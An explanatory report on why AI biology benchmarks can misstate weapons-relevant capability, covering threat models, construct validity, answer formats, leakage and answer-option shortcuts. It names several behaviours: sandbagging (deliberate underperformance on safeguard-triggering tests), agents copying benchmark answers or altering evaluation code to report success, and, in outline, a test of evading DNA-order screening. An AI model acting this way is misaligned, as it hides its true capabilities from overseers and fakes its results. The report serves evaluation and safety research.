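# Why biology benchmarks for AI can misstate dangerous capability: construct validity, underelicitation and sandbagging

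## How a biology benchmark turns a feared capability into a score

Biology benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks that AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers use to test what an AI model knows and can do in the life sciences. Some measure general scientific competence. Others exist because people worry that a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, could help someone make a biological weapon.

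The scores matter because developers tie safeguards to them. In 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that improving test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year for the same reason, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

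### The fear, and why nobody can test it directly

Evaluators have two kinds of people in mind. A novice might use a model to overcome gaps in knowledge and technique that would otherwise prevent an attack. A trained biologist or a well-funded team might use it to work faster or attempt something more ambitious. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, argue that tests should not neglect low-skilled people, because they are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from help, and can still do substantial harm. A state program starts with much greater capability and would ask a model quite different questions.

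Much of the relevant information is already in libraries and on the web, so evaluators care about what the model adds. They usually call this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model that accurately repeats a public web page provides little uplift, though finding the page much faster would count as some. Anthropic is concerned that a model can do things a web page can't, such as sorting reliable information from misleading information and helping when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong.

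Legitimate researchers also want those things from it. Most of the abilities these tests measure are what biologists call dual-use, meaning they serve ordinary science and could also help someone make a weapon.

Researchers cannot safely test whether a model helps people build a biological weapon, because a successful attempt would be catastrophic. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes the closest substitute, a randomized trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. Even this trial may be too impractical or unethical to carry out, according to the essay.

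Past attacks offer limited guidance too. Ackerman and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody who writes these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so the writers must rely on past cases and deduction, and a determined attacker may find a route they did not imagine. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that builds such tests, points out that even after a real AI-assisted attack, investigators would struggle to show that the attacker could not have managed without AI.

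### From threat to number

Evaluators measure an ability related to the threat and infer the danger from the result. They start with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what resources they have and what route they would take. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological test results, gives a worked example. A small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to synthesize a pathogen from the US government's most tightly controlled category. The example assumes that specialized laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so the worrying capability is PhD-level advice on technique that a beginner can follow. To test for it, evaluators give the model short descriptions of virology experiments and ask it troubleshooting questions.

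Each of those steps could be wrong. Technique might not be the main barrier, or a model that answers written troubleshooting questions well might not give usable advice. According to the example, its benchmark also does not specifically include pathogens that anyone has used as weapons.

Ackerman and colleagues use five levels to turn a capability into test items. Broad categories of activity contain elements, elements contain specific tasks, each task gives rise to queries (what an attacker would need to know), and each query leads to one or more prompts, the exact words typed into the model. An evaluator can use this structure to trace any answer back to the part of the threat it bears on and to find parts the benchmark doesn't cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides the making of a biological threat into stages that run from ideation to release and the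 amplification of harm, and a benchmark may cover one stage thoroughly and omit others. Some parts of an attack, such as keeping it secret, involve little biology.

The items come in two broad formats. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions, answered in text and scored against a key or rubric. An agentic benchmark is a set of multi-step tasks that the model carries out with tools such as code and search. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organization, used both formats in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They asked seven models which specialized biology software suits a given job, and many scored at or near 80% when the question was asked on its own. Every model was less accurate when the same kind of question was part of a realistic research scenario. When the models had to operate two of these programs, they often succeeded, but most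 were inconsistent, and failures frequently came from mishandled data or errors in working unsupervised. Someone who saw only the 80% scores would overestimate how reliably these models could do the work.

Next, evaluators run the model, and the score depends heavily on the settings. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which describes a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the UK and the US, treats a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The system is the model along with its standing instructions, tools and any safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the scoring and the resources available for elicitation, which means everything done to draw out the model's best performance, such as prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max"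 can change the score, and evaluators don't always report which they used.

Multiple-choice answers are simple to score. For open-ended answers, a human expert or another AI model applies a rubric, and the grader adds another source of error. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to publish how closely human graders agreed with one another, whether anyone checked an automated grader against human graders, and how many times the evaluators ran the test.

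A percentage still means little without a comparison. Evaluators often use an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on one virology test, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own specialties. The model's score was above the expert baseline, even though it looks like a failing grade by itself.

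The last step is to decide what to conclude from the score. In the worked example from McCaslin and colleagues, the evaluators set a threshold in advance at 60%, the score of human novices with a science undergraduate background. They would take a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. They would treat a score of 60% or above as minor evidence that the ability is present and test further. Setting the threshold in advance matters because evaluators can easily find reasons to be reassured by a score once the release date is close.

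### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A model that declines to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so evaluators separate two kinds of test that can use identical questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes maximal capability evaluations, which test the upper limit of what a model can do before its developer adds protections, from safeguard evaluations, which test what harmful help the model still gives afterwards. Evaluators may use every available means, including further training, to find a model's maximal capability, but they test safeguards mainly by varying the prompts.

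A good safeguard result shows that the protections worked in the configuration tested. As NTI stresses, it does not show that the underlying model lacks the capability. This matters if a user gets around the protections, or if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and others remove the protections. In trials of how much Claude helped people plan a hypothetical weapons acquisition, Anthropic gave participants a version without safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the model could contribute.

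Those trials were uplift studies, which measure people instead of models. One group works with AI, a control group works without it, and the researchers compare the outcomes. These studies come closer than benchmarks to measuring the risk, but they are slow and expensive. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and a well-powered uplift study costs millions. Developers release new models far more often than anyone can repeat such a study, so in practice much of the assessment relies on benchmarks.

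NTI's overview says of all three kinds of test: "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." Risk also depends on whether someone wants to do harm and can get the materials.

### Where the score can go wrong

The errors that can enter along this chain do not all push in the same direction.

| Failure | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Test questions or answers are in the model's training data or within its reach during the test | Too high |
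| Underelicitation | The test run draws out less than the model can do | Too low |
| Refusals | The model or a content filter declines, and the scorer counts the item as wrong | Too low |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms deliberately, by itself or because its developer arranged it | Too low |
| Poor construct validity | The test does not measure the capability it claims to measure | Either |
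| Specification gaming | The model or developer meets the letter of the test without having, or showing, the ability behind it | Either |

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it claims to measure. Critics usually complain that a benchmark makes models look too dangerous, because describing a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the gap between describing and doing large, especially for people without relevant expertise. Part of the gap is tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down and which includes hand skills they learn only by doing.

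But a badly matched test can also make a model look too safe. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions on a benchmark, but whose correct answers together give fairly complete instructions for one task. An evaluator who relied on the average score would underestimate the danger.

Specification gaming raises a score when a model uses patterns in how people write test questions to find the answer without using the biology. It lowers a score when a developer suppresses performance on the particular test that triggers costly safeguards, while the underlying ability keeps growing. SecureBio describes this second case as not hard to imagine. It overlaps with sandbagging, and the distinction matters little to someone reading the score.

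These errors can also occur together. A model might have memorized some answers and refused other questions, and no one could tell from the resulting 50%. SecureBio describes scores as typically lower bounds on capability, since a motivated user with time can often get more out of a model than a standard test run does. That is a reasonable default for the tested ability if the answers have not leaked, but it does not make the score a lower bound on what a beginner could achieve in a laboratory with the model's help.

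### Why low and high scores are unequal evidence

Most of these tests are much easier than the thing people fear. A model that cannot answer written questions about why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through a long series of real experiments. But even with help from a model that can answer them, the beginner may still lack equipment, materials or practical skill. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis of eight AI companies, write that poor performance is a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, while good performance is highly ambiguous. The essay on Planned Obsolescence makes the same criticism and adds that companies respond by making the tests gradually harder, which may leave them without a convincing test when a model becomes dangerous.

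When evaluators infer from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous capability, they call it a rule-out. This is the most useful thing a benchmark can offer. According to NTI, a low score helps only if the test was sensitive to the capability and the evaluators had adequately elicited it from the system. The tested skill must also be one that the attacker needs from the model.

In a hypothetical example, evaluators start with a 20% chance that a model could provide dangerous uplift. A dangerous model would pass their test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 50% of the time because the test is easier than the real task. A fail then cuts the probability of danger to about 2%, while a pass raises it only to about 32%. If the evaluators elicit the model's abilities poorly, so that a dangerous model fails 40% of the time and a harmless one 70%, the same reported fail lowers the probability only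 from 20% to 12.5%.

Whether 12.5% is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm causes delay and expense and leaves legitimate biologists' questions unanswered, while a false all-clear could let a model without safeguards help start an epidemic. SecureBio calls this a catastrophic asymmetry. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* the harm from a false all-clear and *A* the harm from a false alarm, then adding safeguards is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*. If a false all-clear is 20 times as harmful, that happens once *p* exceeds about 5%. With the numbers above, a fail would justify release without extra safeguards if the model was well elicited, but not if it was poorly elicited. A pass would justify safeguards even though the model is probably harmless.

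Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adding the protections. They also point out that developers run many of these tests on their own models and have an incentive to get low scores, which spare them the friction of further safeguards. A false alarm burdens the developer, but if a test wrongly cleared a dangerous model, most of the harm would fall on other people.

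## What the questions and tasks measure

Nobody can score a model on making a biological weapon, so the people who write a biology benchmark need some other argument that its scores are evidence of that ability. Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, and researchers who study AI benchmarks have borrowed psychologists' methods.

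### Validity when there is nothing to check against

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that construct validity becomes an issue when a tester has neither an adequate criterion to compare scores with nor an agreed list of content to sample. An employer who wants to know whether a test picks out good workers can use later job performance as the criterion. A teacher who wants to know how much of a long word list her class can spell needs no criterion, because she can test a random sample of the words. Psychologists call a test's success in sampling everything it should cover its content validity. Tests of biological weapons capability have neither an adequate criterion nor an agreed list, since nobody can run the real task and nobody has a complete list of the problems an attacker would face.

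The tester then has to work out what else should be true if the test measures what it is meant to, and check whether it is true. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further imagined studies, the scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

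A test shows convergent validity when its scores correlate with related measures, and discriminant validity when they correlate little with unrelated ones. A test that shows only convergent validity may be measuring something much broader than the ability it is named after.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity* (1987) that construct validity is the only type of validity, and that establishing it takes several lines of evidence. His later article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. A virology score might be good evidence that a model can explain a failed experiment but poor evidence that a beginner could make a virus with the model's help.

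According to Messick, a test can be too narrow, leaving out important parts of the ability, or too broad, so that scores depend partly on something irrelevant. For example, a history exam can be so wordy that weak readers fail it. Irrelevant clues can also raise scores. Biology benchmarks have both problems, as Messick thought every test did to some degree.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others of the same kind. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and writers of biosecurity tests can't use complete real-world tasks.

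### The three most common question sets

In 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed developers' published reports and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three sets of questions appeared most often.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg think many of the questions read like a science quiz, and suggest this is because the benchmark's makers designed it for research on unlearning, which means removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Textbook-like questions are reasonable for that purpose, since researchers want to see whether the model has lost a body of knowledge. They are a much weaker measure of threat, because a right answer shows that the model has a fact someone could also get from a textbook, but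 gives little evidence of whether it can help a person use that fact.

FutureHouse, a research organization, built the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) to test whether models would be useful research assistants. Developers have used several parts of it for safety testing, including questions on reading figures, manipulating sequences and planning cloning experiments. For the part called ProtocolQA, the writers took public laboratory protocols, planted an error in each, and had models look for it. Ho and Berg object that planted errors may not resemble real mistakes. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

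ProtocolQA is a fair test of whether a model can spot a faulty step in a written protocol. This skill is useful because it is part of working out why an experiment failed. But the question makes clear that the protocol contains an error, whereas in a laboratory the fault may lie in a spoiled reagent or a careless measurement, which reading the protocol would not reveal.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, comes closest to practical work. Its 322 questions deal mostly with troubleshooting virology experiments, and many include images. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. The question writers tried to make the answers impossible to find online. Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it covers practical know-how relevant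 to producing animal viruses.

A right answer on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows that a model can diagnose a problem from a good description of it. The question writer has already picked out the details that matter. A beginner in the lab may not know which details those are, and might leave out the one the model needs to diagnose the problem.

### Moving the content closer to the threat

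SecureBio has since built two text-only tests on the same pattern. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with a few human pathogens that a panel considered especially worrying for misuse. The VCT deliberately left out both areas.

In April 2026 SecureBio ran all three tests on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT, 56.2% on the MBCT and 64.7% on the HPCT. These scores don't establish that the model is better with dangerous pathogens than with routine laboratory work, because the HPCT questions may be easier. Three similar tests with different content could still provide discriminant evidence. If some models did well on the MBCT and badly on the HPCT, while others did the reverse, that would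 suggest that the tests measure different abilities.

World Class Biology, another SecureBio test, has 96 open-ended questions about advanced biology that only a handful of specialists would know. Graders use a rubric that lists what an answer must and must not contain. A trained team might want this specialist knowledge, but a novice probably couldn't use it, so the score is relevant to a different threat from the one most people have in mind.

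With so few questions, the score also depends on which ones were chosen. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 53.2%, plus or minus 0.6 points. That margin presumably reflects variation between repeated runs on the same 96 questions. If each answer were either right or wrong, the standard error from sampling 96 questions from a larger set of similar ones would be about five points.

Ackerman and colleagues built the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) because they thought existing tests covered the threat poorly. They argue that the questions often leave out how the parts of an attack connect, how capable the attacker is, and the non-biological parts of the attack. They also say most tests measure whether an answer is right, but not whether it adds anything to what an ordinary search would find.

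Many benchmark writers avoid the pathogens associated with weapons programs and ask about less dangerous ones instead. Ackerman and colleagues' last complaint is that a model may have learned quite different things about the two groups, because there is less public material on laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen and more on its history as a weapon. A score on questions about the less dangerous pathogens could therefore overstate or understate how well the model would do on questions about the more dangerous ones.

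B3 has 1,010 open-ended prompts. It has no answer key, which reduced the risk of naming real agents. In a pilot, 15 experts in microbiology, biodefense or covert operations rated 942 responses from an unnamed open model for accuracy, completeness, novelty and safety. They also estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each response instead of looking elsewhere.

That last rating captures something an answer key can't, because a beginner may waste weeks on a wrong answer they believe and gets no benefit from a right answer they distrust. But it is an expert's guess about how a non-expert would behave, and the accuracy rating is also a matter of opinion. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 responses, or three to six ratings per response. How informative a B3 result is depends a good deal on how well those raters agreed.

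### How the answer format changes a percentage

Even with the same content, a score of 50% can reflect very different levels of ability, because question formats differ in how often guessing succeeds. On a multiple-choice question with four options and one right answer, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. SecureBio also uses multiple-response questions, in which the model must select every correct answer. If there are four statements, each of which may be true or false, the chance of guessing all of them correctly is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. With ten statements it is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

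Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If *k* is the share of questions it knows and *g* is the chance of a lucky guess, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*. A score of 50% on four-option questions means the model knew about 33% of the answers. The same score on questions that require judging four true-or-false statements correctly means it knew about 47%.

Real test-takers usually know only part of an answer, which lowers their scores sharply in a multiple-response format. The table gives the expected score for someone who judges each statement independently, with a fixed chance of being right, and gets credit only if every judgment is correct.

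| Statements per question | Blind guessing | 70% right on each statement | 85% right on each statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 52% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 8% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |

The virologists could have averaged 22.1% on the VCT while judging most statements correctly. If every question had four independent statements and credit required judging all four correctly, people who judged about 69% of the statements correctly would get that score.

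All-or-nothing marking is a fair measure of the threat when one wrong step would ruin the experiment, because partial knowledge then helps little. But if the user can notice the mistake and try again, a model that gets three points out of four right has been quite helpful, even though it receives no credit.

When Lee and colleagues asked stand-alone questions about choosing software, many models scored highly in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats, even though open-ended questions offer no options to guess from. The research scenarios did lower accuracy, and refusals don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

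### Tasks carried out with software

Agentic benchmarks come closer to testing whether a model can do a piece of work, rather than only describe it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) has three agentic tasks. The first tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that a supplier could make and that join into a specified sequence. The second tests whether it can get around the checks suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. The third tests whether it can write code for a laboratory robot to carry out a standard DNA-joining procedure.

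A program scores the results against fixed criteria and gives partial credit for each one the model meets, which makes the averages hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.73 on the robot task. A model could get that score by writing perfect code in 73% of its attempts, or by making the same serious mistake every time. The difference would matter in a laboratory, where code that measures the liquids correctly but gets the incubation wrong may produce nothing. A perfect score on the robot task is clearer because it means the volumes, equipment, transfers and incubation were all correct, according to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*.

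Liu and colleagues also checked whether model-written code would work on a real robot. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a leading model at the time, and a commercial kit with the supplier's own test DNA. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot and the location of each ingredient. When the code failed to run, the assistant gave the model the error message and the model corrected the code. The researchers did this three times, and sequencing confirmed each time that the DNA had joined correctly.

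The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues think this is because it didn't always check its own code in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the code ran. The automatic score therefore understated what the model could do with a person's help. But three successes are few, and a model that worked only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about once in 20 tries. The researchers did not run this laboratory check on the other two tasks.

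The researchers describe the tasks as largely coding problems. This affects the comparison with human experts, because biologists normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, and some of the experts lost points through programming mistakes. In Messick's terms, coding was an irrelevant difficulty for them. It is harder to call it irrelevant for the model, since anyone using an agent for this work would benefit from its coding. The models were weakest at getting around the suppliers' checks, for which there is no published procedure. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that models apply established methods well but are worse at solving new problems.

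SecureBio's Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE) tests whether models can operate specialized AI tools for biology. It has nine tasks along a protein-design workflow with dual-use potential, one for planning the work and eight for carrying it out. Scorers can compare some answers with a reference file or a list of suitable tools. A newly designed protein has no reference answer, so other AI models estimate whether it would have the right structure and function, and nobody makes the protein to check. A good score therefore shows that the design is predicted to work, and the predictions may be wrong.

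### Hand skills, materials and places to work

A written test can measure some tacit knowledge, though skeptics often say that it can't and that lack of this knowledge is what would stop an amateur. Experienced biologists know things that they rarely write down but could explain if asked, such as which of several likely causes to check first when cells die. The VCT was an attempt to turn this sort of knowledge into questions. A text test cannot measure the somatic part of tacit knowledge, which is physical skill such as handling a delicate sample without damaging it.

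Ho and Berg conclude that high scores on such questions should change the minds of skeptics who think the barrier is tacit knowledge in general. Skeptics who think the barrier is hand skill have less reason to change their minds. Ho and Berg suspect that these skeptics overstate their case somewhat, because virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses consider hand skill important but don't rank it far above other obstacles.

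Robots could also do some of the handwork, as they did in the ABC-Bench experiments. This would reduce the manual skill a user needs, but the user would have to get a robot, set it up and keep it supplied.

Equipment is the other common objection. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A text test can at most measure whether someone knows how to obtain one. It can't show whether the person would get the materials, carry out the procedures by hand, or keep going through repeated failures. But Ho and Berg also note that many people already have access to laboratories, and that an attacker might not need a well-equipped one.

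These omissions do little to weaken a rule-out. Leaving out a way the model could help weakens it more. For instance, a text-only test can't measure whether the model can help by examining photographs of a failed experiment.

### Biology or general ability

To answer a hard biology question, a model has to read carefully, reason and follow instructions as well as know biology. Newer and larger models tend to do all of this better, so their biology scores might rise even if they haven't learned much more biology. The natural way to check is to see how closely biology scores correlate with scores on unrelated tests.

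Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this problem using general benchmark results from the public OpenLLM Leaderboard, not biosecurity benchmarks. Factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores, produced one dominant factor that appeared to be mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, and those abilities influence the scores with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. This suggests that language models have distinguishable abilities, but that size can make scores on almost any two benchmarks rise together.

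Large models may beat small ones on both WMDP and the VCT because they have greater general ability, and they might also beat them on two history tests. If so, their higher scores are weak evidence that the tests measure knowledge of biology in particular. A better comparison would use models with similar general ability but different knowledge of biology, such as one model before and after unlearning. If its biology scores fell while its mathematics and coding scores stayed the same, the biology test would be measuring something specific to that subject.

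The ABC-Bench results don't seem to reflect a single general ability. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 on designing DNA fragments and 0.51 on the robot task, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.70 and 1.00. Across all eight models, the published average scores on the two tasks correlate at about −0.15. This is weak evidence, because there are only eight models and three of them refused at least half of the fragment-design attempts.

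Lee and colleagues gave agents operating biology software progressively more biological information, but this did not reliably improve the results. On one task, many models appeared to do worse. The researchers' explanation is that the extra information didn't address the agents' mistakes, which often involved handling data and working unsupervised. A low score on those tasks may therefore reflect poor general skill with software more than ignorance of biology.

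If a test measures general reasoning along with biology knowledge, that may not matter much for predicting uplift. Messick observed that when the real task requires reading as well as knowledge of the subject, a test that depends on both can still predict performance. Someone who used a model to plan experiments would likewise benefit from its general reasoning as well as its knowledge of biology. The mixture becomes a problem when a model's general ability is a poor guide to its ability in biology, for example because a developer has removed hazardous biology from the training data. A test that mainly tracks general ability would overstate the danger of that model and understate the danger of a specialized biology model with modest general skills.

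## Leaked answers, shortcuts and gamed scoring

Leaked answers, clues in the questions, grading mistakes or a developer's interest in the result can also change a model's score while its knowledge of biology and its general ability stay the same.

### Questions in the training data

Benchmark questions posted online can leak into the web text that developers use to train language models, a problem also called contamination. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so the training data of any model trained on later web text may include its questions and answers.

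For *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), researchers deliberately trained models on test questions. Accuracy on those tests rose substantially, while a measure of general language ability hardly changed.

Developers seldom disclose what is in their training data, but a model's output sometimes shows it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have finished the first and largest stage of training but are not yet chatbots. Each model was given a few solved examples and one test question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 96% of a programming test, including a typo.

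When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost less than two points. The adjusted score probably understates ERNIE's ability, because it would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. But the method detects only word-for-word copying, so it would miss a model that had memorized the answers without the full questions. None of the 20 benchmarks tests weapons-related biology, so these results don't show how large the problem is there.

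### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web can find leaked answers it hasn't memorized. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested AI research agents on six sets of mostly medical questions. The main agent opened a page containing both the question and the answer for about a quarter of the questions in one set, MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

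The agent got about 95% of those questions right and about 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, finding the answers raised its overall score by only two or three points. On 149 science questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult academic test, web access raised the agent's score from 15% to 25%. It found the actual answer to only three of them, which could explain at most two points of the gain.

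For 60 of 100 questions from another medical set, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so finding answers online can't have raised its score much. Some of the 97% may come from answers memorized in training, since the questions have been online for years.

People find leaked questions too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the company Scale AI, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. A few participants found complete questions from HLE and LAB-Bench online. The researchers stopped collecting HLE data early. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, but asked participants not to look at the answers. Both groups could search the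 web, so it's unclear whether any leaked answers would have made the models look more or less helpful.

It makes sense to discount a leaked answer even if an attacker could find it in the same way, because each benchmark question stands in for many problems an attacker might face, and most of those have no answer key online.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by turning off web access, but then they aren't testing the model as people would use it. Wang and colleagues suggest letting all agents search the same closed collection of documents instead.

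### Private questions and canary strings

SecureBio recommends keeping some questions private and adding canary strings to benchmark files. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. If a model later writes the string, it has very likely trained on a document containing it.

A canary string only works if developers cooperate. As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes, it won't stop a developer who wants the test in the training data. Someone who copies a question to a forum will probably leave the string behind. Many benchmarks don't have one. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), these include MMLU, MATH, ARC and HellaSwag, four of the best-known public tests.

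Canary strings can also help detect leaks from a private set. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, attaches one to every unpublished question. But the same string is in its public files, so a model that reproduces it may have seen only those. Separate strings for the public and private questions would show which the model had seen.

Without a canary string, it is hard to tell whether a model has seen a question that appeared only once or twice in its training data. *Excess Separability* cites one published method, based on a model's internal activity, that scored 54 and 52 in such cases on a scale where 50 is chance. The paper recommends that benchmark makers hold back a random set of questions from the start. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the held-back ones has probably seen the published ones.

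Comparing a model's scores on two halves of a biology test may miss modest leaks because the test has too few questions. If SecureBio had split the VCT's 322 questions in half, a model that had seen no leaked answers and scored near 50% overall could easily have scored several points higher on one half than the other. Only a gap of at least about 11 points would be clear evidence of leakage.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good or the answer key is right. Makers of biosecurity tests often have to accept this, because the most realistic questions could be dangerous to publish. SecureBio suggests sharing them privately with outside auditors and publishing a detailed description of the method.

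### Answering without reading the question

A model can pick the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone, even if the question was not in its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three models the answer options from WMDP's biology questions without the questions themselves. Random guessing would score 25%, but the models scored between 50% and 55%. The highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends before WMDP's release, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

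O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on these questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%, and also that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct. A model could therefore score around 50% using little more than these cues.

Some of the models' success without the questions may still reflect real knowledge. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), three options are difficult to recycle and the fourth is a soda can, so a reader who knows about recycling can work out what the question probably was. To separate this kind of reasoning from a shortcut, *BenchMarker* asks the model to guess the missing question and flags an item only if the model picks the right answer but guesses the wrong question.

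O'Brien and colleagues used a simpler rule, removing the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They then compared two small models they had trained, one on ordinary data and the other on data with much of the dual-use biology filtered out.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
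| Ordinary | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered model kept 58% of the ordinary model's lead over random guessing on the full set but 49% on the remaining questions, so the shortcuts had made the filtering look less effective than it was. Both models' scores may have dropped partly because the removed questions were easier.

The researchers also made a version of the test that never presents the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most likely answer as its choice. This method works for 1,076 of the questions, and on those the filtered models did no better than chance.

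Question writers can avoid many of these clues. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends producing the right and wrong options in the same way, with the same author and kind of source. It also recommends pairs of questions in which a small change to the wording changes the answer, since a model that ignores the question will get one of each pair wrong. The VCT's multiple-response format makes guessing harder, but true statements could still be longer or more carefully worded than false ones. Showing models the statements without the questions would be an easy way to check for such clues.

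### Passing a task without doing it

An agentic test usually has no answer options, but an agent may still get credit without doing the work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from several research groups. Web research agents found the benchmark in a public repository and copied the answers. Agents asked to fix a software bug looked at a later version of the code that already contained the fix. Other agents altered the evaluation code so that it reported success.

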